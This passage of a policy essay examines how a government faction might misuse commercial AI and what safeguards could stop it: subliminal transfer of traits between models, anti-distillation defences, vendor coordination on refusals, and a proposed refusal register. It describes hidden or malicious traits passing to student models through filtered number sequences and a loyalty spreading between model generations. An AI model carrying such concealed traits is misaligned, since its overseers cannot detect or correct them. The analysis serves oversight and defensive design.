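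Researchers gave a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. They then had it write sequences of numbers and removed any output that contained anything else. A student model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Asked for its favourite animal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano named the owl about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Other models couldn't reliably detect the trait in the numbers.

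Malicious behavior passed on in the same way. The researchers took a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code and again had it write numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The students still gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher.

The trait generally passed only when teacher and student shared a base model, meaning that they started from the same weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could transmit traits to each other, and they reportedly share the same starting weights. The paper includes a proof that helps explain this. If two models start from identical weights and the teacher's weights then change slightly, any small step the student takes to imitate the teacher, on any input, moves the student in the teacher's direction or at least not away from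 it. The same step has no such tendency when the student starts from different weights.

A rival company that distils Claude into its own base model would therefore probably not pick up a hidden loyalty through harmless-looking answers. This helps a government that buys from several vendors to protect itself against one of them. The risk is greater among a single vendor's models, because successive releases often share a base. Z.AI, for example, built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2. If a vendor trains a new release on an older one's outputs, a trait in the older model could pass to the new one even after engineers had read and filtered all the data. A loyalty could then pass from one generation of AI to the next, as Forethought fears, without any deliberate act.

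Two suppliers may start from the same open-weight model without the buyer expecting it, and one may train on the other's outputs. Their systems would then be less independent than they appear from their contracts, and a two-of-three rule would give less protection.

These experiments leave some doubt about whether a loyalty would transfer this way. The teachers showed their traits openly when asked, and Cloud and colleagues didn't test a loyalty that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The effect is also fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes, such as rewording the prompts, were usually enough to suppress it. But a student built on any base model can copy a trait that shows in the teacher's answers. An agency that wants independent systems should therefore ask each vendor which base model it started from and whose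 outputs it trained on.

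## Can a vendor stop its model from being distilled?

To counter distillation, a vendor can check who gets an account, limit what its interface shows, alter its answers so that a model trained on them learns less, or put a hidden mark in its answers so that it can recognize a copy later. Vendors and researchers have designed all four defenses mainly against outsiders, such as the companies Anthropic accused of copying Claude through thousands of false accounts.

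### Checking accounts and hiding the reasoning

In February 2026 Anthropic announced stricter identity checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types the fraudulent networks had exploited most. It also looks for groups of accounts that act together. A single request for expert data analysis looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

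Account checks identify the vendor's direct customer, who may be passing on requests from other people. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that queries to Moonshot's Kimi models reached Claude, including a request linked to China's army for analysis of CCTV surveillance.

The interface determines how much a copier can learn from each answer. Vendors already limit the token probabilities and reasoning they show, partly as a defence against copying, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026).

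Anthropic added new defenses in the autumn and estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that they had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Most of them protect Claude's reasoning. Older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones, according to KultureGeek's French report *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Two classifiers (models trained to sort requests) check for attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign's start, and since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks.

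The classifiers also block some honest customers. Anthropic puts their false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Suppose the rate is 0.1%, one request in 10,000 is a real extraction attempt, and the classifiers catch every attempt. Out of a million requests, they would block 100 real attempts and about 1,000 legitimate requests, so a blocked request is weak evidence against the customer who sent it. Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the $20 per million tokens assumed earlier, each trillion would be worth $20 million.

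The 90–99% figure comes from Anthropic's own measurements, and nobody has audited it. It counts reasoning tokens taken from Claude, so it leaves out any extraction Anthropic didn't notice. KultureGeek notes that distillers may have moved to other vendors. An anonymous source blamed the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 partly on such safeguards, which modestly supports Anthropic's claim.

A 99% cut in exchanges might still leave enough to copy a single skill. Applied evenly to the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, it would leave 160,000, and the Shanghai researchers used fewer than 11,000 examples. The safeguards probably hinder a company copying a broad range of abilities more than they hinder a small group that wants only one.

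### Making the answers harder to learn from

Antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025 that Libon and colleagues re-examined, changes the teacher's words as it writes them. The vendor's software estimates how much each possible next token would harm a student that trained on it. Since the vendor doesn't know which student the copier will use, it makes the estimate with a small stand-in model. It then makes the harmful tokens more likely. In simplified form:

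new probability of token i ∝ p_i × exp(λ × d_i)

Here p_i is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token, d_i is the estimated harm to the student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0, the probabilities are unchanged. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and harm scores of 0, 1 and 2. At λ = 0.5, their probabilities become about 33%, 32% and 35%, so the least likely token becomes the most likely.

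Every customer gets the altered text. In the original tests on school-level maths problems, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by about 20%. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports that the stand-in model also uses memory and computing time, and that the output sometimes contains nonsensical tokens.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose altering answers only for users the vendor has already flagged as malicious. Their method makes the teacher model write in an awkward style, for example with dense jargon or reasoning that begins with a wrong approach, while keeping most final answers correct. It assumes the vendor has a working detector for malicious users. A wrongly flagged customer would get worse explanations without knowing why.

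Anthropic faced this objection in June 2026, after it secretly limited Claude's help with building frontier models. It apologized, telling customers, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place" (reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, 2026). Secret changes would be riskier still with a government customer, since a federal appeals court has counted even Claude's ordinary training as a form of manipulation.

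*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to leave honest users unaffected. A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens. Normally two accounts that ask the same question get separate random numbers and often different answers. Under this method the vendor derives the numbers from the question's meaning and from how often the account has asked something similar, so different accounts asking similar questions get related answers. Each account on its own sees the same variety as before.

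In the simplest version, 50 accounts that each collect 20 answers end up with 20 distinct answers between them instead of 1,000. If K accounts send T requests each, the student model's error on new questions normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), but under this method it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. With 50 accounts, the error is therefore about seven times larger. In experiments on maths, code and images, the students did perform worse. The method deliberately does not affect customers with one account.

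A watermark helps a vendor recognize a copy of its model, but it doesn't prevent the copying. The vendor makes the model slightly favour certain words according to a secret key. If half the words in unwatermarked text would be favoured ones, a 1,000-word sample in which 55% were favoured would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 samples. Diao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that traces of a watermark survive in a student model even when only a small part of its training data carried it. A watermark could help an inspector who found an unexplained model on an agency's servers, but it can't help anyone find a copy that the faction keeps hidden.

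### What DistillGuard measured

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) compared nine versions of defences that change the teacher's output. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and the student was an older Qwen model with 7 billion. The teacher answered 3,000 maths prompts, 3,000 programming prompts and 4,000 open-ended prompts. For each version, Jiang altered those same answers, trained the student on them, and tested it on 500 competition maths problems, 164 programming problems and 80 conversation questions. Jiang also tested the teacher with each version in place to see what honest customers would lose.

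| Defence | Student's maths | Student's code | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Average loss in teacher's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

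In 26 of 27 results, covering nine defences and three tests, the student kept at least 93% of the score it reached with no defence. Jiang's explanation is that a rewritten answer teaches the student about as well as the original if it is still correct and means the same thing. To hinder distillation, the vendor therefore has to give answers that are wrong or contain less information, and both harm customers. Giving wrong answers to 30% of prompts lowered the teacher's maths score by almost a quarter but barely changed the student's.

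Removing the reasoning was the only measure that had a large effect, and only on maths. It also cut the teacher's own maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%, which is odd, because hiding a model's working after it has solved a problem should not make the final answer less accurate. Part of the drop may come from how the experiment shortened or scored the answers. If many of the shortened answers were unusable, the student also trained on bad data, and hiding the reasoning may protect less than the table suggests. It may also do less harm to customers, since commercial products hide the reasoning and keep the answer.

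The experiment used one teacher and one student from the same family. The student was already capable, so its steady code scores may partly reflect what it knew beforehand. A student from another family might have learned less. Jiang's copier was also as simple as possible, collecting each answer once and training on it unchanged, and Jiang expects a more careful one to do better.

### Effective against which copier?

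Libon and colleagues argue that any claim that a defence is effective must specify the copier's query budget (the total number of requests it can make), data budget (the number of different prompts it has) and interface (what it can send to the model and what it gets back). When they changed a single number in their description of the copier, the student model's loss under a defence called antidistillation sampling fell from about 40% to a few percent. They recommend testing a defence against several kinds of copier and retesting it whenever the interface changes. So far, published defences that alter a model's output have made copying harder but have not reliably stopped a determined copier.

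Libon and colleagues also worry that a regulator or court might accept a defence as adequate because it passed a weak test, and that the vendor might then stop looking for a better one. Anthropic's October figure avoids part of this problem because it comes from real campaigns, whose operators had money and a strong motive. But those campaigns are weak evidence about a copier inside government, who has a valid account, plenty of genuine work prompts and possibly a more generous interface than the public gets.

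### Terms of service, a memorandum and two bills

For now, the vendor's contract governs distillation. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement that using Claude to develop competing models already violates its terms of service. A vendor can close the account of a customer who breaks the terms, but it has little power over a foreign company that works through resellers. The terms may also not cover a faction that trains a private model on Claude's answers to rank people for arrest. Such a model doesn't obviously compete with Claude, so the contract would need to forbid training any model on the answers without permission.

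Kratsios's April 2026 White House memorandum states the administration's position on Chinese distillation, but an adviser's memorandum can't by itself make distillation a crime.

Congress has two relevant bills. H.R. 8283, in the House, concerns the theft of American models and would bind nobody unless it became law. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* describes the AI Cyber Defense Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in late October 2026 and which went to the science committee. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days after enactment to define distillation attacks with industry and develop voluntary standards against them. It names China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Cuba as countries of concern. The definition could also matter within the United States, because it might include an American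 office that copies a model it is allowed to use.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has also recommended ways for developers to detect and prevent distillation. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), Tom's Hardware doubts that these methods will work everywhere, partly because copying is much harder to stop when the answers come from legitimate users.

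### The customer who already has an account

An aide in a security agency is a legitimate user. The agency passed the identity checks when it signed the contract, and its traffic comes from one known customer. Diao and colleagues' method does not affect someone using only one account, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay's takes effect only after a detector flags the user. Antidistillation sampling would affect the agency, but few governments would buy an intelligence tool that its vendor had deliberately made less accurate.

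Anthropic says its newest rules protecting its models' reasoning apply to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models, because most of the abuse comes from new accounts. The rules cover Anthropic's own platform and accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Safeguards that run outside the model would work on the Pentagon's classified networks only if the Pentagon ran them.

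Four safeguards could still work against an authorized customer, and the faction's superiors have some power over each.

The vendor's contract can forbid the agency to train models on the model's answers, and the vendor can sue or leave if the agency does so anyway. But on a classified network, the vendor learns of a breach only if the department reports it. The agency's superiors can also demand looser terms, and an "all lawful uses" clause may permit distillation.

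A vendor that hosts the model can cap requests without asking the agency's leaders, while the department sets the cap on a classified copy. In both cases, a cap high enough for normal work may be too high to prevent copying. An office of 50 people who each send 40 requests a day would receive 2,000 answers a day, matching the Shanghai project's 10,750 examples in under six working days. Limits on one kind of request, such as matching personal records in bulk, would be tighter.

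Someone who knows the office's job can spot requests in the logs that don't fit it, which a vendor usually can't do. As with the log of refused orders, whoever reads the logs must not answer to the faction. An inspector general, a court or a legislative committee is further from the faction's superiors than the agency's own security office, although a department head may still be able to delay or withhold the records.

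**Control over training.** Libon and colleagues assume that a vendor can't control what a copier does on its own computers. If the copier is inside government, an agency owns those computers and can require separate approval before anyone trains a model on them. The rule has to cover jobs as small as the half-hour run that produced the s1 maths model. It would be strongest on classified networks, where moving the restricted model's answers to an outside computer would break a second set of rules. The approval should come from a different agency, because otherwise the faction's superiors can grant it themselves.

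If the faction is an aide and a few colleagues, their superiors are a protection, and all four safeguards can work. If the head of the department leads it, the faction largely controls the contract, the cap on the classified copy and the training approvals. That leaves any limit the vendor enforces on a service it hosts itself, and any log sent automatically to someone the head can't dismiss.

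## Can competing suppliers be made to refuse the same requests?

A vendor that keeps others from copying its model still has competitors who sell a similar service. If every vendor refused the aide's target list, the aide would have to use open-weight models. But each vendor decides alone, and one that refuses loses the contract and may prevent nothing if a competitor accepts.

### When is refusing worth the money?

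Suppose a vendor would earn V from an abusive contract and would willingly pay H to prevent the harm. Its refusal prevents the harm only if every other supplier also refuses, which happens with chance q. A vendor that weighs nothing else will refuse when:

q × H > V

Suppose the contract would bring in $100 million and the vendor values preventing the harm at $300 million. The vendor will then refuse if q, the probability that every rival also refuses, is above one third. If the rivals decide independently, each must refuse at least 76% of the time when there are four of them, and at least 89% of the time when there are nine.

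The outcome can therefore depend on what the vendors expect of each other. If each of five vendors thinks each of the others refuses 90% of the time, a refusal is worth $197 million to it, and all five refuse. If each thinks the others refuse half the time, a refusal is worth about $19 million, and all five accept, even though they care about the harm just as much.

Vendors also have reasons to refuse that this formula leaves out, such as their staff, their reputation, the delay a refusal causes, or unwillingness to take part. Anthropic must have had some of these reasons when it refused the Pentagon in February 2026. Hegseth had told it that no other vendor had raised its concerns, so it can hardly have expected its refusal to keep the Pentagon from getting a model on permissive terms.

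### What the companies' own policies allow

The two best-known company safety policies both take account of what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe risks from biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives a shorter version of the same conditions.

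The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a hacking model and a careless vendor already serves 95 of them. A second vendor that relaxes its rules might add two more, and a third might add one, so each can truthfully report a tiny increase. But if a regulator later shuts down the careless vendor, its customers can move to the other two, so the companies that followed it have made the original problem harder to fix.

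The clause may not last in this form. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's most serious thresholds (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer makes that commitment regardless of what its rivals do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

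Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, makes its promises to delay depend on the position of competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. This delay will last as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until it at least equals their protections. Neither promise applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a refused customer can most easily go elsewhere. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, a clarification it introduced in April.

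The change is smaller than some critics suggest. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who pushed for the change inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments. The post also accepts that Anthropic had let people believe the policy was binding. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to make that declaration.

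Version 3.0 took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei the Pentagon's ultimatum. That week, Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone over catastrophic risk, but it was also alone in refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and weapons. The two decisions are compatible because the company could lose its position at the frontier during a long pause, whereas the Pentagon contract was a small part of its revenue.

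Companies have also slowed down alone since then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and its *People must remain in control of the future* calls the September pause "a real competitive cost". Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. These cases show that vendors will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage to be more cautious than their rivals. But a company that fears losing control of its own model makes itself safer by waiting, whatever others do. It gets no such benefit from refusing a customer who can buy elsewhere, so the pauses are weak evidence that vendors would keep refusing a government.

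### May rivals agree to refuse a customer?

During the Pentagon dispute, the appeals for a common position came mostly from employees. In an open letter titled *We Will Not Be Divided*, people at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to hold the same limits as Anthropic. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, which could work only while nobody knew where the others stood. In the terms used above, they were trying to raise each vendor's estimate of q.

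OpenAI said its February agreement ruled out mass surveillance within the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. Altman also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. These stated limits overlap heavily with Anthropic's two, although the agreement also allowed all lawful uses. The vendors therefore had something close to a shared public position on mass surveillance, but each could abandon it at any time. In February 2025, Google withdrew its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, citing global competition.

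Each vendor may refuse a customer for its own reasons and say so publicly. An agreement between vendors to refuse is riskier, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to restrain trade together. Two Supreme Court cases are particularly discouraging:

- In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a danger to public safety could not justify an agreement to limit competition.
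- In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants had jointly stopped taking cases until the city paid them more. The Court found this illegal even though the customer was a government and many people thought the cause was good.

Unlike the lawyers, AI vendors that refused to compile target lists would not be seeking higher fees. A court might well be lenient toward an agreement among them to refuse, particularly if the requests were illegal, since a ban on selling illegal services harms no legitimate competition. But in "any lawful use" disputes, the customer's lawyers have declared the requests legal.

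The recent antitrust debate concerns a wider kind of agreement, a joint slowdown of AI development. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat such a slowdown as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly help. In September Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request to Congress and regulators as a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, so the scope of what they want is in dispute. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports an attempt to legislate an exemption.

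Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers against new competitors, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made the same complaint. Gomez competes with the companies asking for the exemption, but his worry is reasonable, because vendors that can agree on whom to refuse can also agree to protect their market.

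Others think that safety cooperation needs no antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver just to talk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, making the same point. The division's present head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. But it was still an open question whether coordinated rollouts need special protection when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors about it in November.

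Private plaintiffs can sue even if officials don't object. Nine days after Amodei's September essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. A complaint doesn't prove that an agreement existed, but the prospect of having to fight such a suit gives company lawyers a reason to oppose any joint limit.

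Sharing information carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on what to sell. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could usually share technical details of cyber threats, unlike information about prices, customers or strategic plans. A notice that a vendor has refused a request contains both kinds of information, because it warns of a threat and also reveals to rivals whom the vendor has turned away. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about capabilities or release timing, and that companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

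The antitrust laws don't bind the federal government, so Hegseth could order the same permissive clause for every AI contract, but vendors that jointly insisted on a restrictive one could end up in court. Competitors can lawfully act together on defence matters under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements and gives their members a defence against antitrust claims. But the government would then decide which refusals its suppliers could coordinate.

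Secrecy adds to the imbalance, because even a vendor that saw a classified request couldn't describe it to another unless the government had authorized both to know about it. Vendors can therefore compare only their published policies, while the department can compare all their answers to the same request.

### Denial notices in export control

Governments that control exports have long faced customers who are refused in one country and then try another. Their main response is the denial notice, which a member of an export control group sends to the other members when it refuses to export an item on their shared control lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments, and the Australia Group, which formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons and has more than 40, both use these notices.

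The members then follow a "no-undercut" rule. Under the Australia Group's guidelines, when one government has refused a sale, another may approve an essentially identical one only after consulting the first. "Essentially identical" means the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, going to the same recipient. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar practice for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

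Under the rule, a government can still undercut another's refusal, but it does so knowingly, with a chance to learn why the other refused, and it has to explain itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related technology, requires less. A member that approves an essentially identical dual-use sale within three years of another's refusal only has to report it, normally after the decision.

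Denial notices are confidential, so outsiders can't count the sales they have stopped, but the known failures show where the system is weak. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network had centrifuge parts for Libya made in Malaysia, which belonged to neither group. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and later supplied Pakistan with two more reactors, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them. The other members objected but couldn't stop China, because the group decides by consensus and can't punish a member.

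American law also lets the government respond to a rival supplier by dropping the control. Under the "foreign availability" test, the Commerce Department can lift a control if the item is in fact available from a non-American source, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. In 1989 it used this reasoning to allow sales of a class of desktop computers to the Soviet bloc, over the Pentagon's objections. In 2015 it found that China had its own source of certain plasma-etching machines, which chipmakers use to carve circuits. The United States later put new controls on advanced etching machines and pressed allied governments to restrict their own exports of chipmaking equipment.

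Under both this test and OpenAI's clause, a careless competitor can justify a weaker control. The test is stricter in that "comparable quality" and "sufficient quantity" must be shown for the particular item. The law also gives the president time to keep a control in place while negotiating with the countries that supply the item. AI vendors don't have this option, since a vendor that negotiated with its rivals to stop supplying a customer might be breaking antitrust law.

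### DNA orders and the suppliers who don't screen

Laboratories order custom DNA from companies that make it. Some viruses can be built from their DNA. Companies can screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. In 2006, when few companies did this systematically, a Guardian reporter bought a short piece of smallpox DNA. Several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen every order. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity.

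That leaves about a fifth of capacity outside the agreement, and membership may not guarantee effective screening. In a test described in 2024, the MIT researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The FBI knew about the test. Buying the fragments was legal, and a real attacker would have needed much more skill to use them, so the test measured the screening, not the danger of an attack.

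A later test is more encouraging. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used AI to design more than 70,000 altered versions of dangerous proteins, many of which screening programs failed to recognize. The researchers privately told the programs' developers, and after updates the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Competing suppliers fixed a shared weakness without agreeing to refuse any particular customer. AI vendors could cooperate in the same way on detecting requests for help with a coup, with little antitrust risk.

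But the DNA industry had no equivalent of the denial notice. American guidance advises a supplier that can't resolve its doubts about an order to contact the FBI, but it creates no duty to warn the next supplier. In 2024 the White House tried to strengthen screening with a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A buyer can spread a safeguard through an industry in this way, or use the same power to remove one, as the Pentagon's "any lawful use" order shows.

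### A record that doctors had to read

Patients who misuse opioid painkillers sometimes visit several doctors, each of whom believes they are the only prescriber. American states built databases, called prescription drug monitoring programs, that let doctors and pharmacists look up each patient's prescriptions. Few doctors used them at first. Some states then passed laws requiring doctors, in certain circumstances, to check the record before prescribing.

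Buchmueller and Carey's *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (2018) compared states before and after they adopted each kind of monitoring program, using prescriptions paid for by Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people. Programs that doctors could ignore had no measurable effect. Where doctors had to check the records, the share of opioid users with prescriptions from five or more doctors fell by about 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%. The effect was stronger where the duty applied broadly than where it applied only when doctors were suspicious.

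The reductions are real but modest. Some patients who see five doctors are very ill, so the ideal reduction is less than 100%, though probably well above 8%. Patients could also turn to suppliers the law didn't cover. Kim (2021), in *Must-access prescription drug monitoring programs and the opioid overdose epidemic*, found that heroin deaths rose after states introduced the mandates. Heroin dealers don't check a database, and in that respect they are the closest counterpart here to an open-weight model.

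Another difference from a denial notice is that the database lists the prescriptions a patient obtained, so it includes patients whom nobody refused. This would matter for AI because the aide might get the target list in pieces from different vendors, none of which saw anything worth refusing.

### Which of these conditions does government AI meet?

In all three fields, a shared rule worked better when suppliers had to check before supplying, could see other suppliers' decisions, were few or at least easy to find, and answered to someone the customer didn't control.

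| Field | Duty to check | Shared record | Suppliers | Enforcer independent of the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and chemical exports | Yes, by agreement among governments | Denial notices | A few dozen governments, plus some outsiders | Partly: the exporter's own government decides |
| DNA orders | Mostly voluntary | None for refused customers | Many companies, with about 80% of capacity in one consortium | Weak for private orders |
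| Opioids in states with mandates | Yes, by law | All recorded prescriptions | Very many doctors, all licensed | Yes: state authorities |
| Government AI | None across vendors | None | Eight vendors on the Pentagon's classified networks, plus open-weight models | Courts and inspectors general, mostly after the fact |

Having few suppliers helps, but it isn't essential. States could require hundreds of thousands of doctors to consult the database because a doctor who loses a licence can't lawfully prescribe. Export control works without a strong enforcer partly because there are so few governments to consult. Government AI also has few suppliers, at least for commercial frontier models, so a shared rule among vendors is feasible in principle.

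The hardest condition to meet is that whoever sets the rule must be independent of the customer. In government AI, the customer belongs to the institution that would normally write and enforce the rule, and in the worst case the faction making the request leads the department. By contrast, a doctor's patient doesn't run the licensing board, and a foreign company that wants centrifuge parts doesn't run the exporter's government.

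American wiretap law deals with a similar problem, that of officials who are refused by one judge and try another. An official who asks a judge to authorize a wiretap must disclose all known earlier applications involving the same people or places, and how the judges ruled on them. The law on foreign intelligence surveillance has a similar requirement and also bars a second judge of the special court from hearing the same application.

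### A denial register for high-consequence AI requests

In a similar scheme for government AI, the software would notify a register whenever a vendor's system or a group of human approvers refused a high-consequence request. The register would be run by someone outside the department, such as a court or an inspector general's office that the department can't dismiss. Each notice would list the office that made the request, the type of task, the people or groups it concerned, and the reason for the refusal. Any other system's software would have to check the register before carrying out a high-consequence request.

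If a request matched an earlier refusal, the second system would hold it until a person had consulted whoever refused and recorded a reason for going ahead, as under the no-undercut rule. The requesting official would also have to declare any earlier refusals, and hiding one would be a separate offence. The register would keep completed high-consequence requests too, as the opioid databases keep filled prescriptions. Vendors would see only whether there was a match, not each other's customers or policies. That should reduce the antitrust risk, because each would still decide for itself.

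The staff time could be manageable. If officials retried 250 wrongly refused requests elsewhere each month, consultations of 20 minutes each would take about 83 hours a month, roughly half of one full-time job.

Deciding whether two requests are the same would be hard. An export licence specifies a product and a recipient, but an AI request is free text that the user can reword or split up. The register could match requests by the people they concern instead of by their wording. Two requests about the same 40 organizers would then match even if one asked for a ranking and the other for a map. This method would miss requests that the software never classed as high-consequence, and it would produce false matches when many offices have good reason to study the same people.

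Most of the notices would also come from the strictest models and reveal little about abuse. Reviewers might start approving every match without reading it, just as the five officials with forty notices a day might. Giving more weight to refusals by people than by models would help.

Reporting refusals would give vendors a reason to refuse less, a problem similar to the one GovAI describes in Anthropic's old policy. If each refusal leads to a notice, an inquiry and an annoyed customer, a vendor can avoid all three by training its model to comply. The Pentagon has already excluded a supplier partly over its refusals, and a vendor might fear reporting a customer even more than refusing one. The law would therefore have to require notices from all vendors and protect those that send them, and testers would have to check periodically that the models still refuse what they should.

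The department's most serious objection would be secrecy. A register of high-consequence requests would reveal the work of the government's most sensitive offices, and a spy who reached it would learn more than from any single vendor's logs. The government could keep it on a classified network, split it by level of secrecy and store coded identifiers instead of names, although this would make matching less reliable. Intelligence agencies already disclose surveillance targets to a secret court, so they evidently tolerate some disclosure to an outside body. The register would cover far more requests than the court does, though, and Congress would have to impose the rule on departments that prefer to avoid it.

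Even a register that met all these objections would cover only systems whose software checks it. A department head could leave a new system off the register, though auditors could find the omission by comparing the register with the department's contracts and networks. An open-weight model running on the faction's own computers would not check the register or add to it.

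## What would authorization of a whole class of capability look like, and could it work?

A register of refusals still applies when the aide switches vendors, but only if the new vendor's software checks it. Requiring authorization for the whole class of capability, here any system able to compile the target list, would in principle close that gap. But someone would first have to define the class in words that officials can apply to a system they have never seen.

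Governments often avoid this work by naming products. For example, the US defence act for fiscal year 2026 bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 is more revealing because it dealt with a capability that several companies' models had to some degree.

### A control on two named models

On 12 June the department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which had come out three days earlier. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

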